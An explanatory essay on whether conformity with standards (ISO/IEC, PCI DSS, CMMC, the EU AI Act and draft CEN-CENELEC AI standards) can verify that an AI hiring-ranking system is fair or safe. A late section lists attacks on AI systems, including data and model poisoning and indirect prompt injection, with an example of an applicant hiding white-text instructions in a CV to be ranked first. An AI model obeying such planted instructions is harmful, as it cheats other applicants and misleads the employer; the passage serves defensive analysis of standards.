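# Can Compliance with Standards Verify That an AI System Is Fair or Safe?

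## What does it mean to comply fully with a standard?

A standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or guidance. There are standards for electrical plugs, testing laboratories and how companies protect their data, and standards bodies are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws, including the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems, rely on these standards. Buyers, regulators and the public would like to treat compliance with such a standard as evidence that an AI system is fair or safe, but how strong that evidence is depends on what compliance involves.

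Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and interviews the people near the top. If a standard requires the system to log every ranking, an auditor can confirm this in an afternoon by picking some past rankings and looking for them in the log. If the standard also requires the rankings to be unbiased, the auditor first needs to know what counts as bias. It could mean that men and women reach interview at different rates, or that equally qualified men and women do, in which case the auditor also needs to know who decides which applicants are equally qualified. The auditor can't find these answers in the log. Once someone has settled on a definition, the auditor still needs evidence of how the system treats large numbers of people, including people who have not applied yet.

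### From requirement to certificate

An auditor uses the verbs in a standard to determine what to check. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome. A vendor therefore complies fully when it meets every "shall" that applies to it. Praise for fairness in the standard's introduction doesn't affect the auditor's verdict. For example, if a standard requires that a vendor "shall" keep its logs for a year and recommends that it "should" review them monthly, a vendor that keeps the logs but never reviews them still complies fully.

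Practitioners call checking against a standard "conformity assessment". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, a process, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation.

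The logging requirement is that the system shall record every ranking, with the time and the version of the model. To gather evidence, an auditor might draw 200 rankings from the past six months and look each one up in the log. The auditor then compares the evidence with the requirement and reaches a finding of conformity or nonconformity. If twelve entries are missing, the finding is nonconformity, and the vendor has to correct it, normally by repairing whatever lost the entries. Someone then reviews the whole file and decides whether the vendor has demonstrated that it meets the requirement. If so, the reviewing organization issues a statement of conformity, which is called a certificate when that organization is an independent body. The independent body may repeat parts of the check at intervals, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the vendor no longer meets the requirements.

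ISO/IEC describes an audit as a way to determine "the extent to which" an object meets the requirements, so an audit can find partial compliance. But the decision that follows states only whether the vendor has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements.

(The trade also has a rule about the word "compliance". According to ERA's *Audit findings*, an entry in which the EU's railway agency reproduces ISO's 2018 definition, auditors writing in English speak of compliance when the requirement comes from a law and of conformity otherwise. Hardly anyone outside the trade keeps to this.)

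### What an assessor can verify

"Verify" has an exact meaning in this setting. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, which sets out the basic vocabulary of quality management, defined verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". ISO replaced that edition with *Quality management* (2026) in May 2026, but *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated the same month, keeps the 2015 wording.

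Under the definition, objective evidence can come from observation, measurement, testing or document review, but an assessor verifies only the specified requirements. If the standard for ranking systems contains no requirement on bias, no amount of evidence gathered under it can verify that a system is unbiased. A system that ranked every applicant over fifty below all the others could still fully meet the logging requirement, with a log that accurately recorded those rankings.

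A standard could include the sentence "the system shall be fair", and ISO/IEC would count it as a specified requirement, which it defines as any stated need or expectation. Such a requirement may be general, and an inspector may use professional judgement to decide whether an object meets it. But two inspectors could then reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake, if one compares the share of men and women who reach interview and the other compares the scores of men and women with similar experience. The sentence therefore doesn't meet the criterion in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), a guide for people who draft requirements, which calls for enough clarity and detail that results will be comparable and reproducible.

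### Controls, properties and outcomes

Logging is a control, a technical or organisational measure that someone can check is in place and working. Other controls for a ranking system include a password on the settings page or a rule that a recruiter reviews every rejection. Security audits often work through lists of such measures. Being unbiased is a property, a feature of how the system behaves in use. Controls can support a property. For example, a recruiter who reviews rejections may well catch some unfair ones, but an auditor who confirms that these reviews happen still does not know how the applicants fared.

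People do test for the property directly. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a blog post from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, describes a classic experiment from discrimination research in which the tester submits two CVs of equal quality, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compares the results. Anyone with access to the ranking system could run this test without a standard. CDEI classifies such bias audits as "risk assurance", an open-ended examination of how a system works, and distinguishes this from "compliance assurance", which compares a system with an existing standard.

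The paired-CV test could move from one group to the other. At present it might show that the South Asian-sounding name lowers an applicant's ranking by four places on average, but an auditor couldn't report a pass or a fail, because nobody has agreed how many places are too many. If a standard fixed the names, the jobs, the number of pairs and the largest permitted difference, the auditor could report a pass. The auditor would then have verified only the result of that experiment, which is much narrower than verifying that the system is unbiased, since the CVs don't test, for instance, how it treats applicants with a disability.

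A standard can address a property such as fairness by setting requirements for the vendor's activities or for the system's results. A process requirement obliges the vendor to do something, such as test each release for differences between men and women and record the findings. An outcome requirement sets a result that the system must reach, such as an average difference of no more than two places in a hundred between men and women with matching CVs. A system can fall far short of the outcome requirement even though its vendor meets the process requirement. A vendor that runs the test, finds a difference of thirty places and files the report has met the process requirement, unless the standard also obliges it to act on its findings.

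Outcome and process requirements both have drawbacks, according to *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026), which draws on more than 500 AI standards. Outcome requirements let vendors find their own solutions, but auditors may struggle to check them, vendors can game them, and some organisations won't know where to begin. Process requirements are often easier to verify but can lead to box-ticking. Many standards mix the two. Schiff notes that even the ISO/IEC documents on robustness testing and bias assessment, which raise expectations about performance, often don't set a numerical threshold.

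This fits poorly with the advice that standards writers have had since 2009. ISO/IEC's drafting guide recommends writing requirements as results or outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where pertinent and a method for checking them, and it prefers requirements on the object to requirements on how someone produced it. But its own examples fit this advice less neatly. They include a security management system specified by its effectiveness and continual improvement, with no number attached, and organic farming, where requirements on the process are supposed to result in food free of inorganic contaminants. The farming example suggests that a process requirement can reasonably replace an outcome requirement when people understand well how the process leads to the result and can test the food if they doubt it. We know far less about whether any given way of building a ranking system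 leads to unbiased rankings.

The meaning of compliance also depends on whether the standard covers an organisation or a product. Schiff separates technical standards for systems from standards for organisational processes, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The main international guideline on auditing, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), concerns the organisational type. A vendor with a certificate for its management system has shown something about its policies, responsibilities and reviews. It may sell five products under those policies, and the employer who buys the ranking system has no certificate for that product. A product standard can still consist largely of things the vendor must do, so the distinction between organisation and product is not the same as the one between process and outcome.

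### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds of assessor by their relation to the object being assessed. A first party provides the object or is itself the object. A vendor that checks its own ranking system, or hires a consultant to check it on its behalf, is carrying out a first-party assessment. A second party has a user's interest in the object, like an employer who tests the system before buying it. Regulators and consumer groups also count as second parties when they act for the people a product affects. Rejected applicants neither sell nor use the ranking system, so they would presumably be represented only through such a second party, if at all. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A vendor's own statement of conformity is a declaration, and only a third party's statement is a certification.

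Independent assessment addresses the concern that a vendor has reasons to find its own product satisfactory, but it does little to clarify a vague requirement. Under the drafting guide, writers should frame requirements so that any of the three parties could assess them. If the standard leaves "unbiased" undefined, an independent auditor has to invent a definition, just as the vendor would have.

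### Three conditions

The ISO 9000 definition has three parts: there must be a specified requirement, there must be objective evidence, and the requirement must already "have been fulfilled". Each part implies a condition that a property must meet for full compliance with a standard to verify it.

The standard has to specify the property without leaving the key choice to the vendor. A vendor can safely be left to choose the file format for its logs, since the logs will exist either way, but if it can choose the definition of bias, or how much bias is tolerable, it sets the main part of the requirement itself. The same can happen with safety. CEN-CENELEC's draft on AI risk management requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every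 sector, because a miss rate that people accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to standards for particular uses. A standard for hiring tools could perhaps name one measure and one limit, though CDEI thought it unlikely that any single concept of fairness would be accepted in all contexts.

Someone must also be able to demonstrate the property with evidence they can get. The evidence for logging is on a server, but some of the evidence for bias may not exist, because the employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so two laboratories that run the same test may get different results. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require the measured property to stay stable under controlled variation, instead of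 requiring identical outputs. That seems workable, but somebody must then decide how much variation is acceptable, which brings back the problem of the open choice.

Finally, the property has to hold after the assessment, because the employer will use the system on next year's applicants. ISO/IEC uses "verification" for claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use, where the assessor confirms only that the claim is plausible. An auditor can therefore verify that the difference was under two places in the March test, but not that the system will rank next spring's applicants without bias, however good the March result was. Bisconti and Galisai consider a single evaluation at launch insufficient, because vendors update their models, the mix of applicants shifts, and tuning on user feedback alters behaviour.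 They also point out that repeating the full evaluation each time can cost too much, so the standard has to define which changes require a formal reassessment. An update can also break the logging function, but an auditor can recheck that in an afternoon.

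## Are security standards made of yes-or-no controls?

Security auditors record each finding roughly as a yes or no, but reaching a finding is less simple than ticking a box. People who contrast security with fairness have in mind requirements like logging. They see a security standard as a list of controls, where a company complies if it meets every one, and they think nobody could write such a list for fairness. This view doesn't address whether a company that meets every control is secure.

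### One control, from requirement to finding

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is about as close to a yes-or-no control as security gets. Users have to supply at least two different types of proof to log in, such as a password and a physical key, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Dragonfli Group, a vendor that advises US defence contractors, points out that two passwords don't count, and neither does a password with a security question.

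Businesses that handle payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It requires multi-factor authentication (MFA) for every "non-console" login to the part of the network that holds card data, meaning every login made over a network rather than at a keyboard plugged into the machine. According to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard's text, the assessor examines how the systems are configured, then watches staff log in and checks that they need the second factor. In other tests listed there, the assessor reads the supplier's documentation to see whether someone could record a valid login and replay it, and interviews staff about exceptions. Managers may let a person bypass MFA for a limited time if they document and authorise the exception, so the control can be in place even on a day when an employee logs in with only a password.

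A large retailer may have thousands of servers, and the assessor won't examine them all. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) lets assessors sample servers or people, but not requirements, and leaves the sample size to their professional judgement. The sample must include every type of system in use, the company may not influence the selection, and the assessor must choose a different sample for each assessment. A company that sets up all its servers in one standard way can expect a smaller sample than one that sets them up individually. The sample gives the assessor "reasonable assurance" that the other servers resemble those examined.

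Deadlines are also somewhat flexible. A company that must do something every three months and does it late isn't automatically non-compliant if it has a process for noticing missed dates and followed it. Where the standard requires an activity only "periodically", the company chooses the frequency and justifies it with a risk analysis.

The assessor chooses from a short list of findings. VikingCloud's *PCI DSS v4.0 Removal of In Place with Remediation*, a notice from a firm of assessors, lists four: in place, in place with a compensating control, not applicable and not in place. None of them is for a requirement that is nearly met. The council had tried another finding, "In Place with Remediation", to help companies find areas to improve from year to year, but dropped it after feedback from the industry. Odian (2022), in *PCI DSS 4.0*, describes clients who believe that the level of risk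 can determine whether they comply, and says they misunderstand the assessor's job, which is to check the requirement.

So the result is close to binary, but a company can reach "in place" in more than one way. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* describes two alternatives to following a requirement literally. A compensating control is for a company that can't comply because of a legitimate technical or business constraint. For example, a company with an old server that can't support a second login factor might qualify if it cuts the server off from most of the network and monitors it closely. The customised approach is for a company that could comply but prefers its own design. The design has to meet the requirement's objective, and the assessor has to devise a test for a control that may exist nowhere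 else. The company and the assessor are also supposed to agree that the control fully meets the objective, according to WithPCI, and an assessor who helped design the control is not allowed to assess it.

For administrators, the ordinary requirement is that MFA "is implemented", which is a control. The objective on WithPCI is that nobody can obtain administrative access with a single factor, which is a demanding property. An assessor who reads the settings and watches six administrators log in has good evidence for the control but weaker evidence for the property, since a help-desk employee might still reset the second factor for a caller who sounds convincing. The gap between controls and properties that causes so much trouble with fairness therefore also exists within a single security control.

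### Who picks the controls, and who adds them up

PCI DSS gives every company the same list. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, does not. The organisation assesses its own risks, decides what to do about each, and compares the controls it has chosen with a reference list of 93 in the standard's annex. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it needs, whether it has implemented them, and why it has left out any from the annex. An auditor can challenge a weak justification. But two companies with the same certificate may have different controls, because they face different risks or because one of them tolerates more risk than the other, and a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which. (ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, uses the same device.)

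NIST SP 800-53A, the US standards institute's guide for assessing federal agencies' security controls, uses a more binary format, but the results still require judgment. The assessor splits each control into small statements and marks each one "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second mark can mean that the assessor found a weakness, or only that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. A senior official then reads the marks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official can let the agency run a system with several controls marked "other than satisfied".

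The US defence scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), goes furthest in turning findings into numbers. It covers contractors that hold government information, and most of those with sensitive but unclassified information need Level 2, which has 110 requirements. Under the regulation, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the assessor marks each requirement Met, Not Met or Not Applicable. A requirement also counts as Met if the contractor has described a permanent exception in its security plan, or is making documented progress in fixing a temporary deficiency.

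A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met: five if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the protected data, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. A contractor that met none of the requirements would score minus 203, the bottom of the range given in *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a set of slides from the defence department's chief information officer.

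MFA is one of two requirements that can earn partial credit. Companies usually introduce it first for administrators and remote workers, and a contractor that has done only this loses three points instead of five. The other requirement is encryption. A contractor loses three points if it encrypts the data with a product that lacks federal validation, and five if it doesn't encrypt the data at all. "Encryption enabled", the stock example of a yes-or-no control, therefore has three possible scores in this scheme.

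The two schemes also require MFA for different logins. The CMMC requirement covers administrators who log in at the machine itself, according to Dragonfli Group, while the PCI DSS rules above cover only logins over a network. A company could pass one and fail the other with the same set-up.

A contractor that falls short can still get a conditional status. The rules are in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a copy of the regulation. The contractor needs at least 88 points, 80% of the maximum score, and has 180 days to close the open items. Only one-point items may stay open, with one exception for encryption, and a few one-point items, such as escorting visitors, may not. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, still gave these thresholds on 16 November 2026. A final rule in the Federal Register allows the department to award contracts to companies with conditional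 status.

Under these rules, a contractor can be denied conditional status despite scoring higher than one that gets it. A contractor whose only gap is that ordinary office staff log in to the network without a second factor scores 107 and is denied, because multi-factor authentication is too important to leave open. A contractor that has missed 22 minor requirements scores 88 and can get conditional status, if the rules allow all 22 to be left open. The scheme's designers evidently didn't trust the total on its own, and they were probably right, because it adds up gaps as if they were independent, when an intruder may need only one.

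The future of the scheme is uncertain. In a press release of 13 July, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the US Department of War suspended the phase due to start on 10 November, citing the cost to smaller companies. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the government will carry out some assessments, but assessment by an independent body is voluntary for now. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also wants the scheme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. A task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

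Davies's complaint about timing resembles the one about AI systems that change after their assessment. A network also changes after it is certified, such as when someone adds a server or forgets an update, but its certificate stays the same.

### Does a company that complies count as secure?

The DoD CIO's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) defines an assessment as testing whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce "the desired outcome with respect to meeting the security requirements". The desired outcome is therefore defined by the listed requirements rather than by security itself. Elsewhere in the guide, the department expects certification to give it "increased assurance" that a contractor can protect the information adequately, which is a sensible, limited expectation.

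A fully secure network would withstand every attack anyone might try, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A checklist covers only the attacks its writers knew about and thought worth defending against. Attackers can read the checklist too, and they have good reason to look for what it leaves out.

Heartland Payment Systems, a large US card processor, passed a PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. That year, intruders who had got in through a flaw in a web form were copying card data as it crossed the company's network. In January 2009 Heartland announced the theft, which involved more than 100 million cards. Visa then took Heartland off its list of compliant companies, and Visa's chief risk officer said that nobody had yet found a breached company to be compliant at the time of its breach.

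Visa's defence may be accurate. An investigator who examines a breached network will often find that some requirement had lapsed, perhaps after the assessor left, and a company that kept to every requirement every day would presumably be harder to break into. But this kind of compliance can be judged only after a breach. A shop choosing a processor in the summer of 2008 had to rely on the April assessment, which was favourable. If a breach always counts as proof that the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count against the standard, and the shop learns very little from the claim that compliant companies are safe.

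To judge whether certification works, we would want to compare many organisations, because one breach doesn't show that it is useless. Cyber Essentials is the UK government's certification scheme for basic protections such as firewalls, prompt updates and limits on who has access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. If even half of that difference came from the controls, the scheme would be very good value.

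It is hard to know how much of the difference in insurance claims comes from certification. An organisation that chooses to certify probably has somebody who takes security seriously, and would have made fewer claims anyway. Selection can also work in the other direction, since some companies certify because their customers insist on it, and customers insist when the company holds something worth stealing. Claims also undercount incidents, because a company can't claim for a theft it never notices. A better study would compare similar companies when a rule forces only some of them to certify. The suspended phase of CMMC could have provided something like that comparison.

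The requirements themselves may also be faulty. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier study by Stevens and colleagues that found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards, including requirements that weren't specific enough and missing provisions for continuous monitoring. The 2025 paper applies a similar method to AI. Five researchers read three frameworks line by line, including NIST's AI risk management framework, looking for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written. They recorded 136 concerns, which four industry experts then reviewed.

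The researchers' judgements agreed closely, with reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they were judging documents, and the study doesn't measure how often organisations that follow the frameworks suffer attacks. The researchers also acknowledge that two of the three frameworks were never meant as security standards. I read the study as evidence that organisations rely on such documents for more than they contain. I would put less weight on its precise figures, such as the 69.23% of identified risks the researchers counted as unaddressed in the NIST framework.

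### "Unbiased" and "unbreachable"

Encryption is a security control, whereas fairness is a property of a system, so the two are not directly comparable. An auditor can check whether a company encrypts card data, and can also check a fairness control, such as whether a vendor tests each release for differences between men and women. The claim that a ranking system is unbiased is more like the claim that nobody can break into a network, which no auditor would sign off on.

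Some of the contrast remains, because we know more about how security controls lead to security. MFA protects against a stolen password because the thief lacks the second factor, and anyone can follow that reasoning or test it by trying to log in with a password alone. The purpose PCI DSS gives for the requirement, as listed on WithPCI, is only that a second type of factor "reduces the probability" of a successful attack. If the vendor of the ranking system hides applicants' names from it, this might reduce bias, but schools, hobbies and gaps in employment carry some of the same information, and nobody can say how much difference hiding the names makes without measuring the rankings.

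People also agree more about what counts as a security failure than about what counts as bias. If a stranger copies customers' card numbers, the company, the customers and the insurer will all call it a breach. This agreement lets investigators trace breaches to missing controls and lets standards writers revise their lists. Two inspectors can reach opposite verdicts on whether the same system is biased, so people have to settle whether anything went wrong before they can look for a cause.

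Bias is in one respect easier to test for than security. Applicants don't usually search for the kind of CV that makes a ranking system discriminate, so a test on a representative sample of this year's applicants gives some indication of how the system will treat next year's, if the applicants and the system stay much the same. But a network that withstands 999 of the 1,000 attacks in a test can still be breached by the first competent intruder, because intruders look for the attack that works.

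### Where AI weakens the link

AI systems are software, so much of ordinary security applies to them. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could reduce some risks to AI if organisations had guidance on how to apply them. They also thought that parts of the subject were still being researched and might not be mature enough to standardise exhaustively, and they noted that existing standards seemed to lack measures of robustness.

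The European standards bodies have since drafted a standard for those parts. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also known as prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026 and may still change. It is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements that the EU AI Act places on high-risk systems, and it leaves conventional security to other standards. Its subject is attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn and respond:

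- In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the data that developers use to train the model, or data that the system retrieves later.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that developers build into their own model.
- In model evasion, the attacker crafts an input that makes the system go wrong. A small change to a picture, for instance, can lead a system to misidentify what it shows.
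- In a confidentiality attack, the attacker uses the system's answers to work out its training data or to copy the model.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the system will later read.

The ranking system can illustrate the last of these. An applicant adds a line of white text to a CV, invisible to a recruiter, instructing the system to rank this candidate first. The vendor may have MFA on every account and encryption on every disk, but neither prevents this attack, because the applicant hasn't broken in. Most conventional controls separate people who are allowed to do something from people who aren't, and applicants are allowed to send CVs for the system to read.

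The draft organises its measures by type of attack. For data poisoning, for example, it has separate headings for preventing the attack, detecting it, responding to it, resolving it and limiting its effects. A later clause covers testing, including adversarial tests, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. The draft aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, which is more than a list of things to switch on. It also warns that nobody can eliminate all the risks, that the measures are not guaranteed to stop every possible attack, and that their effectiveness depends on the data, the model and the setting.

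They also acknowledge that the techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This resembles the compensating control in PCI DSS, but there is less to compare the substitute against. When a retailer replaces MFA on an old server, the assessor knows roughly what MFA would have achieved and can check whether the replacement comes close. There is no comparably reliable defence against hidden instructions in a CV to use as a benchmark. Researchers can prove for some models that small changes to an input won't alter the output, but adding a sentence of white text isn't a small change of that kind.

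Suppose the vendor installs a filter that looks for hidden instructions in CVs. An auditor can confirm that the filter is running, as with any other control, and can also test it on 500 doctored CVs. If it catches 480, its success rate on those CVs is 96%, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. The rate on next month's CVs may well be lower, because by then some applicants will have learned what the filter looks for.

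## What do AI standards require today?

The EU AI Act covers the vendor's ranking system but sets no pass mark for its filter. Systems that rank job applicants are "high-risk" under the Act, as are many systems used in policing, education and border control, and many that act as safety components in machines or medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name, must meet a list of requirements before the system goes on the market. These requirements are legally binding, but most of them depend on a word such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" or "acceptable", and lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail.

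### The wording of the Act

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system. The provider has to identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible, until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider makes it first, because it runs the risk management system, and a regulator may disagree later. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It chooses these itself, but must do so before testing.

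Article 10 requires the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test its system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine them for biases that are likely to endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. A provider that did both conscientiously could arguably meet Article 10 with a system that still ranked women somewhat lower than equally qualified men, although an employer who relied on those rankings might break discrimination law.

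Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. One of its changes extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as the employer, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Comparing how the system ranks applicants of different ethnic origins requires such data, but the permission doesn't settle how large a difference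 is tolerable.

### The presumption of conformity

EU product law has left technical detail to standards since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Legislation contains only "essential requirements", and the Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard that supports them. If the Commission reviews the standard and finds it satisfactory, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard then becomes a "harmonised standard" with legal effect. Authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

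In its reply, the Commission describes companies that rely on a cited standard as "automatically deemed compliant". Bisconti and Galisai say more cautiously that the provider still has to comply with the law, but the burden of evidence shifts. A provider that tests for bias in its own way has to defend its method in detail, while a provider that uses a cited standard can point to a method the Commission has already reviewed. A regulator could still show that the second provider's system breaches the Act, but would have to produce the evidence.

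The European Commission's formal request for AI standards limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", and an annex to each standard lists which articles its clauses support. If a standard covers data quality but not robustness, following it gives the provider no presumption on robustness. A standard gives no presumption until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, even if CEN and CENELEC have already published it. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects that a cited standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

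The Commission reviews AI standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties instead of the company's competence or resources. A standard that met these criteria would closely resemble the bias test described earlier, with its fixed names, jobs and limits. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

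### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The first draft standard to reach a public vote, which covered quality management, failed. National standards bodies voted until the end of January 2026, and the draft fell short on both the number of members in favour and the share of the population they represent. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that they also sent 1,288 comments. The drafters met in London for five days in March to work through disputed points. According to the regulation database Digital Policy Alert (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted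 the revised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October.

By then lawmakers had postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028.

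EN 18286 was still the only cited standard in October 2026. The drafts that matter most for fairness and safety were at earlier stages, as ETUC's newsletter, the risk management draft and a July list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, show. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

| Document | Subject | Part of the Act | Last reported stage |
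|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Article 10 | Draft; the committee aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality of data sets | Article 10 | Draft, with the same June target |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 | Draft, in three parts by July 2026 |
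| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft, still under development in July 2026 |

In February the committee also had a draft on accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also covers. Portail Qualité's July list of major projects doesn't include that draft.

So in late 2026 the vendor of the ranking system could get a presumption of conformity for how it runs its organisation, but not for its product's risk, bias or accuracy.

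### Standards for running an organisation

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning a documented set of procedures and responsibilities for designing, testing and monitoring their products. This content is more modest than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard "changes everything".

In the October 2025 draft, which failed the vote, CEN-CENELEC defined quality as the characteristics of an object that fulfil regulatory requirements. It noted that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also covers customer expectations. A high-quality ranking system in this sense is one that complies with the Act, though a buyer might take "quality" to mean that it ranks well. A provider that wants to know how accurate its system must be therefore has to go back to Article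 15.

The first requirements in that draft concern planning. The provider must determine which legal requirements apply to its systems, decide which systems the quality management system covers, and write a compliance strategy. For each essential requirement, it must choose whether to use a cited harmonised standard, a Commission specification, another standard, or its own technical solution. The draft's example of the last option is a maker of fall detectors that develops a method in-house after studying the risks of fall detection. The provider also sets its own quality objectives, which must be measurable.

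An assessor can check nearly all of this from documents and interviews. The standard has whole clauses on resources and competence, which seems to conflict with the Commission's preference for requirements on the product. This is probably because Article 17 itself concerns the organisation, so a standard that supports it can hardly avoid covering the organisation too.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international counterpart. Its annex lists 38 reference controls on matters such as AI policy, responsibilities, impact on individuals, data and event logs. The organisation selects from them as it would under ISO/IEC 27001. Under one control, the organisation defines its own requirements for data quality and makes sure that its data meet them.

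A company can't use ISO/IEC 42001 to gain the presumption for Article 17. The European Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable because its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If the ranking system discriminates, for example, the vendor can insure itself against a lawsuit, but the insurance does nothing for the rejected applicants. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the system's impact on people. CEN and CENELEC have still been considering adopting it as a European standard, though ETUC reported that nobody intends it to become a harmonised one.

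### Draft standards on risk and bias

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, comes closer to addressing how safe an AI system must be. A provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause. It compares these estimates with its criteria, adds protective measures where a risk is too high, and tests whether they work. Finally, it evaluates the remaining risk, hazard by hazard and then overall, and keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale.

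For the ranking system, one hazard might be that gaps in employment lower an applicant's ranking too far, which would affect many people who took time off to raise children. The vendor could decide that the risk is acceptable if no more than one in 200 qualified applicants misses an interview for this reason. Another vendor could set the limit at one in 20. Both could follow the process fully because, in CEN-CENELEC's words, the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

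The draft places some limits on the provider's choice of criteria. It has separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and annexes on fundamental rights and on evidence for the criteria. The criteria must be objective, and the provider must take into account the state of the art, which the draft describes as what people currently and generally accept as good practice. An assessor could presumably object to a limit of one in 20 if most competitors managed one in 200. But good practice is a weak guide in a young field, where competitors may have published no comparable figures or may all be doing badly.

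The sentence about risk levels comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which uses almost the same words about manufacturers. The draft also takes several definitions from that family of documents. Regulators have accepted this arrangement for devices for years. But a device maker can often compare its product with established treatments and with standards for that type of device, while a vendor of ranking software has much less to compare its own with.

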